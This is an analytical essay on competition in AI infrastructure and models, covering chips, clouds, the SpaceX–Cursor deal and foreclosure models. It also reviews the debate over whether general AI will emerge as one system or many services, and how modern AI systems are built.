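Nvidia sells more than 80 per cent of the graphics processors (GPUs) used for AI, according to the OECD report *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). An 80 per cent share adds 6,400 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of market concentration. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct production costs, is above 70 per cent. That margin gives its customers a reason to design their own processors, much as German steelmakers bought coal mines when a cartel raised the price of coal.

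Switching away from Nvidia is expensive because most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. A customer who changes chips may have to rewrite code and retrain engineers. The largest companies can spread that cost over very large numbers of chips, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all design some of their own. The OECD notes that outsiders typically could only rent these chips through the designer's cloud.

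In June, OpenAI (2026) announced its first chip, Jalapeño, which is for inference (running a trained model to answer users). OpenAI did the core design, Broadcom turned it into something a factory could make and supplied the networking, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks. TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. The finished systems will go into data centres owned by Microsoft and others. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil Jalapeño, a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft is expected to buy 40 per cent of the chips. OpenAI has therefore taken over the core design but still relies on specialists for the rest of production.

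In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) describe tests in OpenAI's laboratories in which OpenAI's chip beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test on several leading open models. OpenAI's own benchmarks included two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. A chip that runs competitors' models this well can't be tightly coupled to OpenAI's own. OpenAI has become more vertically integrated, but its engineers can still change the model without redesigning the chip.

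OpenAI says the chip took nine months from initial design to the final version sent to the factory, and that its own models sped up the work. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring. Both figures are short for an advanced chip. If AI keeps making chip design faster, more companies may be able to afford their own chips, though independent chip designers would benefit from the same tools.

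Even with Jalapeño, OpenAI still depends on its suppliers. The company expected to install only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), and it needs other chips to train its models. Roach (2026) reports in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* that the company also plans to keep Jalapeño for its own use for now.

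Meanwhile, Nvidia has expanded towards its customers. It bought the networking company Mellanox, runs a cloud gaming service and publishes its own Nemotron models, so it competes with some of the companies that buy its chips. TSMC has been more careful and still sells no chips of its own design. In 2024 its management said that 99 per cent of the world's AI accelerators, the specialised processors that include GPUs and chips like Jalapeño, used TSMC technology. A company that replaces Nvidia's chips with its own will usually still depend on TSMC.

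China may become a separate market, more because of governments than because of any change in the technology. American and Chinese restrictions have limited Nvidia's sales there, and in 2025 Huawei had an estimated 28 per cent of the Chinese market for AI accelerators, compared with Nvidia's 54 per cent.

### Laboratories that rent from their rivals

Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* gives them 74 per cent of the world market in 2023, while the 2025 report gives their share only as more than 60 per cent. Both figures cover cloud computing in general, so neither shows who controls the capacity for AI.

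Several leading laboratories rent computers from companies that sell competing models. In November 2024, Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic, which named Amazon's cloud its primary training partner. In October 2025, Anthropic also agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, although its Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. OpenAI has rented capacity from both Microsoft and Google.

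A laboratory that tunes its software for one supplier's chips is exposed to hold-up. But a cloud company that owns shares in a laboratory has some reason to treat it well, because the company loses part of its investment if the laboratory fails. Using several suppliers also reduces the risk. Anthropic trains and runs its models on three kinds of chip, so no single supplier can easily stop its work.

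Smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius specialise in renting out AI computers, and even Microsoft rents from Nebius. Some of these specialists depend on Nvidia for more than chips. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and agreed to buy its unsold capacity through 2032.

Many of the industry's deals fall between ownership and ordinary purchase. In September 2025 Nvidia announced it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. AMD's supply agreement gave OpenAI an option to acquire 10 per cent of AMD. A simple map of ownership would leave out these ties, as it would have left out the Japanese carmakers' shareholdings in their suppliers.

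The cloud companies have probably helped competition between models so far. A start-up can rent a data centre instead of building one, just as a fabless chip company doesn't need its own factory. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, argues that cloud companies made it much easier to start an AI company, and it found little evidence that they had unduly limited developers' choices. It also warns that this could change if customers become locked in or if open services close.

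### SpaceX and Cursor

Cursor, an application for writing code with AI, began as a specialist that let customers choose among models from several developers. In April 2026 SpaceX, which already owned xAI, said it had the right to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it. WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) reports that SpaceX chose to buy the company, at six times the price of working with it. The article suggests that Cursor's access to expert programmers was part of the attraction.

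SpaceX's purchase of Cursor took effect on 14 August. Few businesses had adopted xAI's products before then, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Cursor needed computing power to train its own models. It announced that it would gain access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs and presented the model Grok 4.6 as an early result of the two companies' joint work.

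Two weeks later OpenAI announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models before then. It said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts. The market research firm IDC (2026) explained the decision commercially, saying that OpenAI placed strategic value on controlling how its best models reach developers. OpenAI's Codex competes with Cursor, so both explanations could be true.

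OpenAI then reversed its decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reported on 3 December that a new deal would keep OpenAI's models in the product, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build. SpaceX now owns the data centres, the Grok models and the application, but the application still offers a competitor's models.

### Many models and falling prices

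The model layer looks much more competitive than the chip layer. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. The number of active models rose from 22 to 453. Most of these models are far from the best available, so the OECD also counts the developers on its "AI Economic Frontier", the set of best-performing models at each price. That number rose from two to eight in about three years.

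Few models stay on this frontier for more than a few months. The OECD cites research by Demirer and colleagues (2025), who found that both technology giants and specialised laboratories often lose their places. However, nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China.

The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, halving about once a year. Customers don't necessarily spend less, because AI agents use far more tokens, the fragments of text that developers charge for. If the price of a token falls by 80 per cent but a task uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

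These figures don't measure market share, and the OECD warns that data on it are hard to obtain. Eight companies on the frontier could have similar sales, or one could account for nearly all sales. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic because entering it is so expensive.

Evidence on switching is also limited. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many models through one interface. Applications there commonly used several models at once. Some new models took customers from competitors, while others mainly attracted new use. OpenRouter makes switching easy, so its customers probably switch more often than a bank that has built its systems around one model.

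Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put pressure on prices because a customer can leave a supplier without training a new model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. The count indicates how widely people adapt Qwen but doesn't measure how much anyone uses the derived models. Alibaba makes money from open models by charging customers to run them on its cloud.

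AI companies can quickly change whether they release their models' weights. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but kept those of Muse Spark private in April 2026. OpenAI moved slightly the other way in August 2025, when it released the open-weight gpt-oss models but kept its best ones closed. A company that builds its product on open weights can keep the version it has already downloaded, but has no guarantee of getting the next one.

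### When a supplier gains by degrading rivals' access

A company that sells access to a model and also owns an application may want to give competing applications worse service. It could answer their requests more slowly, limit how much text they can send or withhold new features. Economists call this foreclosure when it shuts rivals out of a market.

Suppose a supplier could move 10,000 customers to its own application by slowing a rival's service, and each customer is worth $100 a year. The supplier would gain $1 million. Slowing the service would be profitable if the supplier lost only $600,000 in access fees because the rival shrank, but not if the rival could take $3 million of business to another supplier.

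Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, turns this trade-off into a formal model with one supplier and several identical rivals. The quality of an application is

Q = αq + (1 − α)e,

where q is the quality of its access to the AI model, from 0 to 1, and e is the work its own developer puts in. The weight α is high when customers mostly care about the AI model and low when they mostly care about the rest of the product.

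The supplier chooses q for its own application and for its rivals. Under the choice that maximises its profit, the gap between the two is

Δq = (1/γ) × {αm·s₁[(1 − s₁) + s₂] − pρη/q₂}.

The first term in the curly brackets is the supplier's gain from making its own application better and its rivals' worse. It depends on the supplier's profit per customer m, its share of customers s₁ and each rival's share s₂. The second term is the access revenue at stake. It depends on the price of access p, the probability ρ that a rival enters the market, the quality q₂ that rivals receive, and η, the percentage by which entry rises when that quality improves by 1 per cent. The parameter γ measures how steeply the supplier's costs rise with quality.

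The gap grows when the AI model matters more to customers or when the supplier's application is more profitable. It shrinks when access fees are higher or when poor service drives more rivals away. A supplier that earns little from access and a lot from its own application is therefore the most likely to discriminate.

A gap in quality between a supplier's application and its rivals' doesn't prove that the supplier is holding them back. Suppose α = 0.8, m = 2, s₁ = 0.5, s₂ = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and pρη = 0.112, with all of these fixed. The supplier gives its own application a quality of 0.80 and its rivals 0.40. A supplier with no application of its own would give the same rivals √(0.112 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.47. Only 0.07 of the 0.40 gap therefore comes from making rivals worse, and the rest comes from the supplier investing more in its own application. A regulator who measured only the gap would greatly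 overestimate the harm.

The model's biggest weakness is that it assumes a single supplier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell businesses access to their AI models on a large scale, and software that routes requests between them makes switching easier. Besanson argues that the model applies best where a product relies on the particular features of one AI model. By this reasoning, OpenAI had little to gain from cutting off Cursor, which could offer Claude and Grok instead. The reversal in December is consistent with this, but a single case complicated by legal and personal disputes is a poor test.

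Besanson also applies the model to four companies, relying partly on public data and partly on personal judgement, and concludes that Google and OpenAI have the most to gain from foreclosure. Microsoft began using several companies' models in March 2026, which limits its ability to favour one. Anthropic has little to gain among consumers but more in coding, where Claude Code competes with products that run on Claude.

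A supplier can also withhold its best model from most customers. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone but gave the stronger Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing the model's hacking ability. Such a restriction can be justified on safety grounds and still give the selected organisations an advantage over their competitors. Besanson expects this advantage to last longer than one from faster service, because competition between ordinary models doesn't erode it.

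### When joint ownership helps

Joint ownership can also make customers better off. Xu and colleagues study this using a two-period model with an established AI developer, a new developer that enters in the second period, and a deployer that builds an application.

In the first period, the established developer sets its fee and decides how much technical information to publish. The deployer then decides how much to spend on adapting the developer's model for its users. As people use the application, the deployer learns how the model behaves, which makes it cheaper to adapt again. In the second period, the deployer can keep that model or switch to the newcomer's.

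If the developer and the deployer merge, the fee between them disappears. The merged firm spends more on adaptation and gains more experience, both of which help users. But in the main version of the analysis, it also commits to its own model, even if the newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt.

Suppose that the extra adaptation in the first period is worth $30 million to the firms and their users together, and that in the second period the newcomer's model would cost $50 million less to adapt, before counting any savings from experience with the old model. If that experience saves the merged firm only $10 million, staying with the old model costs $40 million more than switching, and the merger does $10 million of net harm. If it saves $40 million, staying costs only $10 million more, and the merger does $20 million of net good. Mergers therefore tend to raise welfare when experience with a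 particular model is very valuable, and can lower it when that experience saves little.

Cursor's developers can learn from which suggestions programmers accept or reject, so learning may be strong in coding. SpaceX also continues to offer other companies' models, so customers have not yet lost the choice that the analysis assumes a merger would remove. The case for the purchase would weaken if SpaceX dropped those models while they were still better for some tasks.

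Xu and colleagues also find that forcing a developer to be fully open can backfire. When a deployer learns a lot from working with a model, the developer has a reason to charge a low fee at first, because that experience will keep the deployer as a customer. Full openness makes switching so easy that the developer stops trying to keep the deployer and charges a high fee immediately. The deployer may then adapt the model less than it would without the rule. This problem can disappear if the deployer's experience is equally useful with other models. The effect of an openness rule therefore depends on how much of their knowledge deployers can use with other models, which nobody has measured well.

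### Competition policy

In three of the six AI supply markets the OECD compared, one company has more than 80 per cent of sales: ASML in advanced lithography machines, TSMC in the manufacture of advanced AI chips and Nvidia in GPUs for AI. In the other three (high-bandwidth memory, cloud computing and chip-design software), the three largest companies together have more than 60 per cent. The OECD did not define these markets as a competition authority would, so the figures are only a guide to where problems could arise.

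The OECD doesn't treat this concentration as harmful in itself, since large profits can reward invention and encourage more of it. It sees both benefits and risks in vertical integration. A company that owns several layers can coordinate investment across them and avoid charging a profit margin at each one, and a large company from one layer may be the only one rich enough to challenge the leader in another. But a company that dominates one layer can also refuse to supply its competitors in the next, or sell two products only as a bundle.

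Government officials and experts discussed these risks at an OECD meeting in December 2025. The *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026) describes access to computing power as a central source of advantage. It recommends clearer terms of access and technical standards that make switching easier. It also suggests that authorities look at how many capable innovators remain, because market shares can quickly become outdated.

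Competition authorities in OECD countries had taken little enforcement action in this area by late 2025, though some investigations were under way. BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, argues that authorities should act only on evidence of specific harm, because mistaken intervention could deter innovation. The OECD sees risks both in mistaken intervention and in acting late, which might allow a few companies to entrench their positions.

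Besanson proposes rules that would apply before any harm is proved. Suppliers would have to give competing applications the same quality of service as their own, disclose how their assistants choose between services, offer fair terms and explain who gets access to restricted models. The equal-service rule resembles the one that the 1982 decree imposed on the Baby Bells, but the Baby Bells had no long-distance business of their own to favour. Under Besanson's rules, an AI company would still have its own application and a reason to favour it, and a regulator would have to detect small differences in speed and features that could also have innocent technical causes.

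## Forecasts of general AI as one system or many services

AI capability could gather in one general system or many narrow ones, regardless of who owns the industry's layers. Researchers have debated which will happen, usually in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task people routinely perform. Earlier writers on the dangers of AGI often pictured a single agent that improves itself. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, offered an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019).

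### General ability as a collection of services

In Drexler's proposal, a service performs a bounded task for a client. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering, but its task ends once it has translated the text. A large enough collection of such services could cover every task, so "comprehensive" describes the collection's range as "general" describes an AGI's.

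New tasks keep appearing, so a collection of AI services must include some that create other services. These developer services would interpret a request, propose a design, train and test a system, and upgrade it after release. Drexler identifies general intelligence with this ability to develop new abilities, rather than with the abilities themselves. A translation system, for example, doesn't need to know how to build AI systems. As AI automates more of AI research, the technology could improve very quickly without any system rewriting itself.

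Self-driving cars illustrate the separation. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, their developer collects more than 11 years of continuous driving experience daily. The developer uses it to train an improved version, which it tests and sends to every car. If the training costs $100 million, each car's share is $1,000. A car that learned only from its own trips would learn far more slowly and could not spread the cost.

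Drexler expected many services mainly because of specialisation. Organic chemistry and customer relations have little in common, so different people can learn them at the same time, and nobody gains much by merging the two jobs. He expected the same of machines, predicting "diminishing returns" from extending one system's ability to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge.

A second reason is that developers can test a component with a known function, reuse it elsewhere and have other components check its work. A system that learned about people only by observing roads might rarely see a child chase a ball, while a separate model of human behaviour could learn this from playgrounds. An all-purpose agent would need the same abilities in one opaque system, which Drexler considered harder to build and no more useful. Even so, he thought somebody would probably build such agents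 unless others actively prevented it, partly because good AI services would make them easier to build.

One of Drexler's examples, a translation system from 2017, is weaker evidence for the argument than it seems. In that system, a managing component sent pieces of each sentence to a few "experts" chosen from thousands of small networks. The experts came to specialise although nobody had assigned them subjects. But engineers had trained the manager and experts together as one model, so the example shows division of labour inside a system and is little evidence about whether separately built systems will do better.

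The proposal concerns the architecture of products and doesn't require many firms. A participant in a later debate recalled Drexler saying that the whole collection of services could fit on one floor of the AI company DeepMind's building.

### Hanson's two kinds of lumpiness

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion from the history of innovation. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) compares the fear that one AI system will take over with Marx and Engels's prediction that a few giant firms would come to run the economy. Most scholars no longer expect this to happen if firms are left unregulated. Hanson also argues that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, so one laboratory is unlikely to get far ahead of the others.

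Hanson calls innovation "lumpy" when it arrives in a few large pieces. Suppose that AI improves through 100 advances of 1 per cent each, and that ten laboratories find an average of ten each. A lucky laboratory that finds 15 will be about 5 per cent ahead of an average one. If a single advance brought the whole improvement, the laboratory that found it would be 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as good as the others.

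Hanson had earlier proposed a way to measure lumpiness. If researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the results follow nearly the same distribution in most fields. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually unequal, but Hanson expected no large difference from other fields. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had pointed instead to AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the game Go without studying human games. Hanson replied that one large advance is weak evidence of the usual size of advances, just as one large earthquake is weak evidence of the usual size of earthquakes, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

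Even if advances are small, one firm may make most of them. In the example, a laboratory that made 60 of the 100 advances, with the other nine sharing the rest equally, would be about 74 per cent ahead of each of them. Something like this happened in chip manufacturing, where TSMC's lead helped it win further orders. No firm took over the whole computer or chip industry, but Microsoft and TSMC each came to dominate a layer. This history therefore supports Hanson's view more for whole industries than for single layers.

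AI laboratories had not shown this kind of compounding by early 2026. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, Naam counts four changes at the top of a model leaderboard in four weeks of late 2025 and finds no company that had turned its lead into faster progress. That fits Hanson's forecast, although first place can change hands when the top models are almost equally good. This could change if a laboratory's own models speed up its research so much that rivals can't catch up.

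Hanson distinguishes the lumpiness of innovation from the lumpiness of tasks, and Drexler's subject is the second. A task lump is a set of tasks that one system does much more efficiently than several would. Many small advances by many laboratories could produce a single system that does everything, and one huge breakthrough could improve thousands of narrow services. Hanson's evidence about innovation therefore bears on competition between laboratories but doesn't settle how their systems will be designed.

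Hanson applies the economics of make-or-buy decisions to tasks. By analogy with firms, AI services should stay separate unless their work needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract. The analogy is reasonable, but firms and engineers can have different reasons to integrate. A firm may own a supplier to prevent hold-up, for example, while an engineer may train two functions together so that they can share knowledge.

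### Training the whole system at once

Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of artificial neurons, had already given critics a reason to expect large task lumps. In a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) accepted that services would come first, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a monolithic agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. End-to-end training had beaten structured approaches in computer vision and language processing, and the same seemed to be happening in robotics.

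A structured speech translator might have one component that transcribes the words, another that translates them and a third that speaks the result. If each handles 95 per cent of sentences correctly and their mistakes are independent, about 86 per cent come through all three stages correctly. The written text also loses the speaker's tone of voice. End-to-end training adjusts a single network that turns speech directly into translated speech, so every part can change to improve the final translation. This avoids the performance loss that Christensen attributed to fixed interfaces, but engineers can't inspect or replace individual stages as easily.

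Drexler's report had already replied that a general system's tasks differ in their inputs, outputs and measures of success. Training one system end to end on both witty conversation and skilful driving, for example, seemed to offer little advantage. Drexler later wrote to Shah that a unified agent looks simpler only because people hide its mechanism inside an opaque box.

The exchange narrowed the disagreement. Shah still expected integrated systems to replace structured ones at any particular task, but thought it reasonable to predict that each system would specialise in a bounded task. If one end-to-end system translated and another drove, Shah would be right about how each service is designed and Drexler about the number of services. A commenter suggested an intermediate design, in which a language service learns from the errors of all the services that use it. Shah replied that this would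 make the language service's internal representations harder for people to interpret.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that modular parts would prevent a unified agent, because somebody could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, then give both access to the internet. Shah pointed out that nobody would have trained this combination as a whole to pursue a single long-term goal. It could still act as one agent, so one can't tell whether an AI system is monolithic by counting its components.

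Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, discussed the model with Drexler before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). In passages that Hanson quotes, Ngo argues that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and that combining modules for a new task may itself require a broad understanding of the world. He also argues that if many services need similar faculties, building them once in a single system would be more efficient.

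Hanson replied that critics too readily dismiss the history of software and business. He argued that current machine-learning systems have plenty of internal structure and that broader ones will need more. This is a reply to anyone who expects a general system without internal structure, but not to Shah, because an end-to-end system can have elaborate internal structure without any part that another firm could replace.

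### One training run for many tasks

The argument about shared faculties became much stronger after 2019. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Developers increasingly built foundation models, which they train once on broad data and adapt to many tasks. In 2023 the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett, who still agreed with much of Drexler's account, argued that it had missed this development.

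Barnett compared two imaginary worlds. In one, automating each task costs $1 trillion. In the other, building a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task costs $1 trillion in both worlds, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion in the first world and $1.009 trillion in the second. A general model spreads a fixed cost over many tasks, as Stigler's specialist spreads one over many customers.

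Barnett concluded that automation could arrive suddenly, contrary to Hanson's forecast. The size of the jump is uncertain, because general models also improve gradually. Barnett estimated that a model that can automate almost everything would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation as one that can automate a few valuable tasks. Developers might make that increase in many steps.

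Because of high fixed costs, Barnett also expected only a few suppliers of the best general models. The small number of developers on the OECD's frontier of quality and price loosely fits that forecast, but the number has been rising and includes developers of cheaper models as well as developers of the best ones.

Barnett still expected specialised products, because a general model costs more to run than a smaller one made for a single job. A translation service, for example, could do without most of the knowledge that an AI chief executive might need. Such products would be derived from the same original model, so a fault in that model could spread to services that look independent when counted as separate applications.

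In 2023, after the rise of language models, Drexler conceded that a single technology could provide many services, which weakened the argument that general agents must be more complex. Drexler also argued that general ability makes specialisation easier, since developers can adapt one model to many focused roles. This describes well how companies use foundation models, but it makes the services forecast harder to test, because a single model with a thousand sets of instructions can now count as a thousand services.

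### Copies of GPT-4

In a 2023 exchange, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that Barnett had been too generous to Drexler. He said OpenAI's GPT-4 was more unified than a reader of Drexler's 2019 report would have expected. Its copies had the same memories and largely the same values, and they all changed when OpenAI upgraded the model. Kokotajlo therefore considered the millions of copies in use to be only a handful of AIs in the sense that mattered to him.

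Barnett answered that GPT-4 was general but not unified, because it performed bounded tasks and its copies did not work together towards a long-term goal. A human assistant may also have many skills even though the economy divides labour among specialists. Kokotajlo replied that identical copies would have little reason to split into factions if they later became capable agents.

Kokotajlo and Barnett were partly arguing about different properties, and the 2023 evidence supported Kokotajlo about training and Barnett about behaviour. A million copies of one model are a single product in the sense that one training run produced them all, but they become a unified agent only if their actions serve a common plan.

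Kokotajlo said that millions of specialised versions of the largest models, owned by different companies, would favour Drexler's view. Kokotajlo saw this beginning with smaller open models but not with the largest. The many published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen are a step towards that outcome, but their number alone doesn't show that different companies rely on them.

Kokotajlo also thought that if AI began to improve very rapidly around 2035, the world might look more like Drexler's forecast, but that if this happened in 2026, it would happen inside one of the large laboratories. The 2026 prediction is about firms, and it could come true whether the laboratory built a single agent or a large collection of services.

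### General ability from a network of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) return to Drexler's idea, with AI agents in place of services. They argue that general ability may first appear in a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. To write a financial report, one agent might ask a second to search for news, a third to extract figures from company filings and a fourth to write code that analyses them. The first agent would then combine the results.

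The case for many specialised agents rests partly on cost. Businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough for a task rather than pay for the best one. The software around a model also makes agents specialise, because software that improves an agent's work in one field can make it worse in another. Agents can then trade or share their skills through common interfaces, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate. The network of agents will remain sparse if connecting them stays expensive, but it could grow very quickly if standards bring transaction costs close to zero.

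The patchwork account leaves open how many different models are involved. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents may be copies of one base model, which could make them easier to coordinate. A network of identical copies would divide work as a patchwork does but would rely on a single trained model, so it would be weak evidence for a market of independent specialists.

Part of the original evidence, the claim that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours, is also out of date. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This removes one reason to divide the work, but simpler agents still have a cost advantage.

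They suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Such a network may be hard to notice. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on the hypothesis, argues that an operator could trigger coordinated behaviour by improving only how agents communicate. Tests of individual agents would then miss the change. In the paper's model, crude agents can sustain "a coder and a reviewer" but not an organization.

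Other papers defend collections of specialists on different grounds. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes societies of domain specialists that together provide many of the useful properties of AGI. Such a society would have to cover enough fields, settle conflicts between its members and transfer knowledge between fields. The last requirement is demanding because general models do this well. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of experts would count as general intelligence even without a common principle behind its abilities. This is mainly a claim about what "general intelligence" should mean, rather than a prediction that specialists will outperform a general model.

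*Position* (2026), which presents systems of agents as a path to AGI, points out that no single model leads on every benchmark. This shows that customers can gain by choosing between models, but not that AGI needs several models, because each competitor may itself be monolithic and a later one could lead on every benchmark.

Clark (2026) reports in *My agents are working. Are yours?* that Drexler still describes AI as an ecology rather than a single system. But a summary posted with *how and why to read drexler on ai*, a guide to Drexler's recent essays, lists the future of economic concentration among the questions he leaves underexplored.

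### Observations that would count against each forecast

A fair test must define what counts as one system before anyone looks at the results. Even in the same industry, counting applications favours Drexler, while counting base models favours Kokotajlo. The tests below therefore treat versions of one base model as related products, and treat copies of them as one agent only if the copies pursue a common plan.

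| Forecast | What it concerns | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler: many specialised services | Products | One system keeps improving across unrelated fields, and specialised systems offer no advantage in cost or quality |
| Hanson: many small innovations | Markets | A few advances give one laboratory a lead that others cannot close for years |
| Hanson: make-or-buy analogy | Firms and, by analogy, products | AI companies absorb services that they could easily specify and buy from others |
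| Shah: end-to-end systems win | Products, within each task | Separately trained parts keep winning when both designs have ample data and computing power |
| Barnett: general models serve many tasks | Products, and concentration in the model layer | Training a new model for each task costs less than adapting a general one, or small developers routinely match the best general models |
| Kokotajlo: AI becomes more unified | Products and firms | The most capable AI consists of separately owned models with different memories and goals |
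| Tomašev and colleagues: general ability may first appear in a network | Products and markets | A single agent becomes generally capable before any network of weaker agents does |

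## How AI systems have been built: single models and assembled parts

Forecasts of whether AI will take the form of one general system or many services depend partly on which design works better, and engineers have tried both. They first built speech recognisers, translation software and self-driving cars from separate components. A single trained network has since replaced nearly all of those components in speech recognition and translation, and self-driving cars are moving toward the same design.

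Around 2010 a typical speech recogniser had three main parts: an acoustic model that matched sounds to units of speech, a dictionary that listed the units in each word, and a language model that estimated which words were likely to follow one another. Engineers at first used neural networks only for the acoustic model. In 2019 Google put a recogniser on its Pixel phones that used one network to turn sound directly into letters. The new recogniser needed 80 megabytes, while the old design's map of possible word sequences took up almost 2 gigabytes.

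Until 2016, Google Translate used a phrase-based system. A phrase table stored short phrases with their likely translations, learned from texts that people had translated. Another component scored how far phrases moved within the sentence, and a language model scored how natural the result sounded. A search program combined the scores and picked the best sentence. Engineers could improve the language model without changing the phrase table.

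Google replaced all this with one network that read the whole sentence and then wrote the translation piece by piece. Human raters scored translations from 0 to 6. From English to French, the old system averaged 4.93, the new network 5.30 and human translators 5.50, so the network closed almost two-thirds of the gap. Google reported that errors fell by about 60 per cent on average across several major language pairs. The raters saw isolated sentences, so the test missed mistakes that only appear in longer texts. The test also couldn't show how much of the improvement came from training everything together and how much came from using neural networks at all.

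Self-driving cars have usually had one component to detect objects, another to predict their movements, a third to plan a path and a fourth to steer and brake. In early 2024 Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a network trained on video clips. Waymo still uses separate components. It trains them together but keeps an explicit description of objects and road features between them. Engineers can therefore check what the car detected, which is very useful if the company has to explain a crash.

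### Why a trained network has no clean interfaces

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. The training program measures the error in the final output and works out how a small change to each weight would reduce that error. It then changes all the weights at once.

Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight a, then by a weight b, and should learn to multiply by 6. It starts with a = 1 and b = 2, so an input of 1 gives 2, which is 4 too low. Raising a has twice the effect of raising b by the same amount, because the second stage doubles the first stage's output. The training program therefore changes a by twice as much. The right correction for each weight depends on the current value of the other.

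Training might end at a = 2 and b = 3 or, from a different starting point, at a = 3 and b = 2. Both networks correctly multiply by 6. But if an engineer joins the first stage of one to the second stage of the other, the result multiplies by 4 or by 9. In Ulrich's terms, the stages are coupled. A large network has this problem across billions of weights. Its layers pass each other fixed-length lists of numbers, so a layer from another network may fit, but no specification defines what the numbers mean.

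Engineers can still add parts to a trained network. They can attach an image-reading network to a language model, though they usually have to train a connection between the two. They can also train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour for one job, but it generally works only with the model they trained it on.

The 2017 translation system that Drexler cited was a mixture-of-experts model, a type of single model that looks more modular than it is. A router inside the model picks a few of its many small networks, called experts, to process each token. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B, for example, has about 122 billion weights but uses only about 10 billion for any one token, which saves a lot of computation. Developers normally train the router and the experts together, as in Drexler's example. Each expert does only part of a calculation, so it cannot answer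 a question alone, and nobody sells experts separately.

Researchers at Meta tested a partial exception in 2024. They trained copies of a model separately on mathematics, code and encyclopedia text, then combined the copies as experts. They still had to train the combined model so that its router could learn which expert to use.

### What surrounds a model in 2026

Most AI products now surround the model with a good deal of ordinary software, which engineers call a harness. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) compares the result to a computer, with the model as its processor and the software that runs an agent as its operating system. The paper presents this as an analogy and reports no new experiments, but the comparison is a useful guide to the parts.

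Tools let a model act. The model writes a request in a set format, such as a search query or a piece of code, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model sees. A model also needs memory because it can process only a limited amount of text at once, and its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The harness saves notes and documents outside the model and retrieves them when they seem relevant. Lin and colleagues compare this to virtual memory, which lets a computer run programs too large for its main memory by moving data to and from a disk.

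A router outside the models chooses which complete model handles each request. If a small model costs 1 cent a request, a large one costs 10 cents and the router sends 80 per cent of requests to the small one, the average cost falls to 2.8 cents. The saving is worthwhile only if the router correctly identifies the hard requests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned for longer. OpenAI said it planned to combine both abilities in a single model, so it regarded the router as temporary.

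An agent can also start subagents, each with its own instructions and a fresh context. A subagent might read 50 pages and return a paragraph, which keeps the full pages out of the main agent's limited context.

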